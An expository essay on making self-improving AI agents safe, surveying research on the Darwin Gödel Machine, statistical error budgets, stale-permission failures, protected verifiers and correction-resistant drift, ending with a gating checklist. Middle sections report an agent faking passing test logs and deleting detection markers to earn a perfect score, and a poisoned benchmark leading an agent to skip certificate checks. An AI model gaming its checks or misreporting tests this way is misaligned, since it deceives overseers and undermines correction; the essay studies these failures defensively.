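Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with coding tests. Their system starts as a single coding agent, a Python program built around a language model whose parameters stay fixed. The program has one tool for running commands and one for editing files. It improves by repeating this cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A version's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has.
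2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which creates a new version.
3. The new version attempts ten coding tasks. If it still runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive and attempts 50 more. On the main benchmark, a version that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the top two gets another 140.

The archive also keeps versions that score worse than their parents. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that lineage at iteration 4. Deciding whether to keep a version for further edits is therefore separate from deciding whether to deploy it.

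After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Progress soon levelled off when the researchers used the original agent as the editor throughout, and removing the archive also made the results worse.

Small tests are noisy, and choosing the best of many versions favours versions that scored well by luck. An agent that can solve 20% of tasks will solve at least four out of ten about 12% of the time. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the best version scored 38%, seven points more than on the full benchmark. But luck cannot explain most of the gain. When a newer language model replaced the original, the final SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent scored 19%. The final agent also doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot,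 which was not used to select it.

### Removing the evidence of an error

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that co-developed the system, reports that the agent sometimes wrote a fake log in which tests of its code had run and passed, instead of running them. The log then became part of the text the model worked from, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

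The researchers tried to have the system fix this problem itself. They added special markers to tool use, wrote a scoring function that used the markers to detect faked results, and asked the system to improve its score. Many versions offered real solutions. Others removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. One of these got a perfect score, because the function scored a version without markers the same as one without errors.

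Preventing the system from modifying the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive did not help, because it could still modify the evidence those rules used. The researchers discovered the trick by reading the archive's record of changes, which was practical for a run of 80 versions but would be much harder for a company whose agents propose thousands of changes a day.

A benchmark can also introduce a fault that later scores do not reveal. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a poisoned benchmark, whose tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates. In response, the system gave itself a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A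 clean benchmark removes such an instruction only if some task penalises it.

### A budget for mistakes

If a system tests enough useless changes, some will pass by luck, even if nobody has tampered with the test. Suppose the system proposes 50 changes that do nothing, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a total error budget for the system's whole life. Each change needs an improvement certificate, which is statistical evidence that it raises the score on a stated objective. The *k*th test may wrongly accept a change that brings no improvement with probability at most αₖ, and these probabilities must add up to no more than the budget. For a budget of 5%, one possible schedule is

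αₖ = 0.05 × 6/(π²k²).

The allowed chance of a mistake is 0.030, 0.008 and 0.003 for the first three tests, and 0.000012 for the fiftieth. Over infinitely many tests, these allowances add up to 0.05, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The chance of making at least one mistake is never more than the sum of the individual chances, so it stays within 5% however many tests the system runs. The tests don't have to be independent, but each needs valid evidence of its own, gathered after the system has chosen the candidate.

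One kind of certificate works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit and stakes half of the holdings on the candidate at every task. Each task multiplies the holdings by 1 + X/2, where X is the candidate's score minus the present version's score, on a scale from −1 to 1. When a change is useless, the holdings do not grow on average, and the chance that they ever reach 1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore check after every task and accept the change as soon as the holdings reach 1/αₖ.

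At the first test the target is about 33. A candidate that succeeds at every task would reach it in nine tasks if the present version fails them all. At the fiftieth test the target is about 82,000, and the same candidate would need 28 tasks. Smaller improvements are much harder to certify. Wu and colleagues calculate that a candidate that wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45% would pass 29% of the time at the 5% level, given up to 512 comparisons. At the tenth test of a similar schedule, it would pass less than 5% of the time.

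In a further test on a real image classifier, the first candidate improved accuracy by 11.7 percentage points on the development data and by 11.9 on 25,000 freshly drawn examples, so the gate accepted it. The second gained 0.4 points on the development data but lost slightly on freshly drawn examples, so the gate kept the first.

Simulations show that the budget is only sometimes worth using. In 2,000 runs of a numerical task, a gate that used only eight comparisons accepted at least one change without benefit in 76.5% of runs. The budgeted gate never did, but it used nearly nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test with no overall budget also accepted no such changes in those runs, and it used fewer comparisons than the budgeted gate. In another set of simulations, the budget mostly kept out changes with no effect, but it also kept out some good ones, which lowered final performance.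 The budget is most useful to someone who expects to run many tests and for whom even one bad change would be damaging.

The certificate does not show that the tested objective is the intended one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a budget cannot fix a misspecified objective, contaminated data or an altered evaluator. For example, the grocery agent's merged discard entries could receive a certificate at any level.

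### Gains that hide losses

A change that fixes recent failures may also break something that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, measure the two effects separately. Let Z be the present failure rate, L the amount by which better results on failed tasks raise the overall score, and δ the largest average change that the gate permits on tasks that went well before. The overall gain is then at least

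L − (1 − Z)δ.

Suppose the grocery agent fails at 20% of its tasks, and a fix for those failures would raise its overall score by 3 points. If the gate allows results on the other tasks to change by up to 5 points, the overall score could still fall by 1 point, since 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1. With a limit of 2 points, the overall score would rise by at least 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 points. The gate must also subtract an allowance for measurement error from this minimum gain.

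The formula counts every permitted change as a loss, even if some are improvements. This makes it safe but puts a ceiling on improvement. With a limit of 2 points, an agent that already scores above about 98% can't pass the gate, however good its next change is. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses can raise the ceiling, though certifying smaller gains takes more testing.

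### When old scores outlive the old rules

A correct test result can also go out of date. Suppose the grocery agent has to ask for approval before each order, and a new version saves time by remembering the answer. It asks again only when the approver's entry in the permissions file changes, and it passes every test. The parents later let their teenager approve orders, but a setting in their own entry can suspend this right. When they suspend it, the teenager's entry stays the same, so the agent keeps ordering on the remembered approval. This breaks the rule G(act → permitted), although nobody has edited the agent or the formula.

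*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang et al., October 2026) reports an experiment on this kind of failure. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that may act only with permission. The first program, called the founder, checked permission before every action. Each check used 12 units, while looking up a permission's local version number used only 1. The editors had to reduce the units used without weakening the rules, so caching permissions was an obvious saving.

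The main experiment followed 48 histories, half with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and half with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code for choosing parents and updating the archive came from the Darwin Gödel Machine or from OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system. For the first eight rounds, every selected program passed every test. After that, permission depended on something new, either a grant further up a chain of delegation or the current classification of the resource. Changes in these did not alter the local version number, so a cached permission could be out of date without any sign of it. The founder still worked correctly because it checked permission every time.

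The editors received the new rules and tests immediately under all three methods, which differed in how the system chose the program to run. The first ranked the archived programs by their scores from when they were first tested. The second updated all the scores before the search continued. The third left the search unchanged and applied the current tests only when choosing a program to run.

| How the system chose | Rounds | Unsafe on the original tests | Fully correct on the original tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
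|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 60 | 22 of 48 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed scores | 60 | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |
| Old scores | 100 | 22 of 48 | 10 | 24 | 9 |
| Current tests at the time of choice | 100 | 0 | 48 | 6 | 42 |

The "original" tests here are the main set, including those for the new rules. With old scores, the same 22 unsafe programs stayed in use through round 100, even though each of their archives contained a correct program. The unsafe programs kept their high rank because they had passed the old tests using few resources. When Zhang and colleagues refreshed the scores in one such case, the system switched to an existing repair before the editor wrote any new code.

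The independent tests combined events in ways that had not appeared during editing or selection, such as longer chains of delegation. They exposed failures that even fresh scores had not revealed. In one history, the chosen program was correct at round 20, unsafe at round 63, correct at round 68 and unsafe again at round 93. A different edit caused each failure, and the main tests detected neither.

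In a separate experiment with 72 histories, 22 ended with an unsafe program in use when nothing was rechecked. Rechecking only the programs that the system used as starting points for edits left that number unchanged. Rechecking only the program about to run reduced it to zero on the original tests and two on the independent ones.

### What runs when every candidate fails

A gate that rejects every new version usually leaves the present one running. This is sensible if the present version works, but it can keep a faulty program running if that version has failed the same test. Zhang and colleagues applied the full tests to 432 sets of candidates, each consisting of the present program and two proposed edits. In 25 sets, no candidate passed. Keeping the present program left an unsafe one running in 14 of these sets and an otherwise incorrect one in 11. Falling back to the founding program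 gave a correct one in all 25.

The 14 unsafe cases came from only three lineages of programs, all edited by the model Qwen3 Coder, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The problem also occurred with other models. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to repair 42 failed programs, everything failed in 6 and 8 cases, respectively. With the same candidates and test results, falling back restored safety in all of these cases, while keeping the present program restored it in none. In another study, the gate correctly rejected the running program 346 times, and each time the system ran the same unsafe code again.

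The fallback also needs testing, because after the permission rules changed, 20 of 72 programs that had most recently passed all the old tests were unsafe. If no program passes the current tests, the remaining option is to pause. The researchers created this situation in 24 histories by adding a requirement that even the founder did not meet. The editors produced a working repair within one round in 23 of these histories and within two rounds in the other, so the pause would have been short.

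Whether a repair succeeded also depended on which program the editor started from. The 42 failed programs came from Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder. After six rounds of trying to repair their own failures, these models left 14 programs unsafe when they edited the failed code and one when they edited the founder. The starting point made almost no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

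Programs could still improve under these precautions. In a larger study of 288 histories, programs that faced the full tests from the start all ended up correct and used 43% less computation than their founders. When full testing began only in the fourth round, programs used 61% less, but only 193 were fully correct. These figures exclude the computation used for testing, which is more than the programs save if each version handles only one batch of work. At 100 batches per version, the total with full testing was 63% of the founder's.

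These results all come from small, controlled tasks in which the starting version and the tests were correct. Few real systems begin with a version known to be correct, and if a household has never had one, its only safe fallback is to place its own orders.

### Keeping the standard out of the system's reach

The safest design lets the system change how it works as freely as possible but gives it no control over what counts as success. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, built an agent that writes mathematical proofs in the language Lean and can rewrite its own prompts, tools and methods. A small fixed program decides whether each proof counts by rechecking it in Lean against the original statement, regardless of what the agent reports. The program also rejects proofs that contain placeholders for missing steps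 or commands that could swap in a different theorem. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of its files. If the agent alters a protected file, the fixed program undoes or rejects the change and records it.

The agent improved under these restrictions. Its starting version solved 12.7% of 244 problems kept out of its training, and the best version the researchers evaluated solved 45.1%.

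An agent can also make a proof easier by editing the statement it has to prove. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMATHEORIA*, had to prevent this while AI agents wrote nearly a million lines of Lean about the classification of finite simple groups. Before an agent starts work, their system hashes every existing statement and definition, producing short fingerprints that in practice change whenever the input does. Each time the agent stops, the system computes the hashes again, rejects the work if any differ, and lists the statements the agent must restore. The system hashes Lean's internal form of each statement because Lean code can change how other Lean code is read, and a comparison of the source text might miss that.

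The household could protect its goal entry and the definition of a "discard" in the same way. But a hash protects a statement whether or not it is correct. In a small trial by Nie and colleagues, only six of ten statements translated from the mathematical literature were correct before review.

Some hazards can be detected neither by the agent nor by the tests. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, a simulated robot arm could revise its own written instructions. A revision was accepted only if the arm passed at least three more validation episodes and was no less safe. With the accepted versions, the arm passed 18 to 42 more of 99 unfamiliar episodes than with the starting version. However, all seven times the arm touched the table during unfamiliar tasks, it was using an accepted version. Part of the finger extends 12 mm below the tip whose position the robot's tools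 report, so the agent could not learn that a height of 12 mm was dangerous. The paper concludes that the motor-control software has to enforce the clearance, whatever the agent's instructions are.

### Changes that make a system harder to correct

Changes that each pass a test can together leave a system unable to learn from new data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a program that sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. The program raises the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its score. At degree 19 it can reproduce any labels on 20 points, including random ones, so a perfect score on 20 examples no longer shows that it has learned anything.

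The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if the VC dimension of everything it could turn itself into stays bounded. Changes that improve an agent's results now raise its utility, but they can also make it more flexible than the guarantee allows. Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility–learning tension.

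Their solution accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The new version must stay within a family of limited VC dimension that the designer chose in advance. It must also beat the old version by at least 2ε + τ on validation data, where ε is the largest likely error in any measured error rate and τ is the smallest real gain worth having. If ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured gain must be at least 7 points. Every accepted change is very likely to bring a real gain of at least 1 point, so an agent that starts with a 30% error rate and can get no lower than 10% can make at most 20 changes. Because the family is fixed in advance, the same validation data can be used to test every change.

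The theorem covers the worst possible data. Large neural networks often learn well even though they could fit random labels, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but may still learn. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such limit because it can write any Python program. Its success on new benchmarks is evidence that it learned something general, but that success doesn't guarantee anything about the next version.

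*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), by the same three researchers, applies this idea to safety. It argues that a system can stop responding to correction without any motive to resist it, because its own changes have damaged how it learns. For example, an agent might learn from both task scores and human corrections, and each self-modification might halve the weight it gives to corrections because this slightly improves its scores. After ten changes, a correction would have about a thousandth of its original effect, yet the agent may still pass every test of its present behaviour. Alternatively, an agent might obey each correction only in the exact case that prompted it.

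The argument is plausible, and researchers have observed ordinary neural networks losing some of their ability to learn during long training. So far the only direct evidence is a small synthetic study, and the researchers do not claim to have confirmed the effect in deployed systems. But a designer can test for it with little effort. Wang and colleagues suggest giving each version a standard batch of corrections and measuring how far its behaviour changes. They also suggest reserving some capacity for future corrections and preventing ordinary optimisation from using it up. The household could tell a copy of each new version that oat milk now counts as milk, then check whether the copy changes its orders, its waste records and its answers about what is in stock.

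### A checklist for the gate

1. Compare the score with a measurement that the system cannot influence. For waste, this is the measuring jug.
2. Keep the gate, the test data, the logs and any error markers where the system has no permission to write. Hash the goal and its definitions, and reject any version that changes them without a signed revision.
3. Fix the candidate before choosing the tasks that will decide its fate, and keep some tasks that play no part in selection.
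4. Set an error budget for the system's whole life. Assign each test its share in advance, and charge the budget for failed and abandoned tests as well.
5. Count losses on tasks that used to go well separately from gains on tasks that used to fail.
6. Store each score with the rules and conditions that applied at the time. When any of these change, retest every version that might run, including the fallback.
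7. Decide before testing what will run if nothing passes. Use an earlier version only if it passes the current tests, and otherwise pause.
8. For hazards that the agent cannot observe, build fixed limits into the equipment or software that carries out its actions.
9. Teach each candidate a new correction and check that it applies the correction to related cases.
10. Have a person read the changes behind any sudden jump in the score, starting with the perfect ones.
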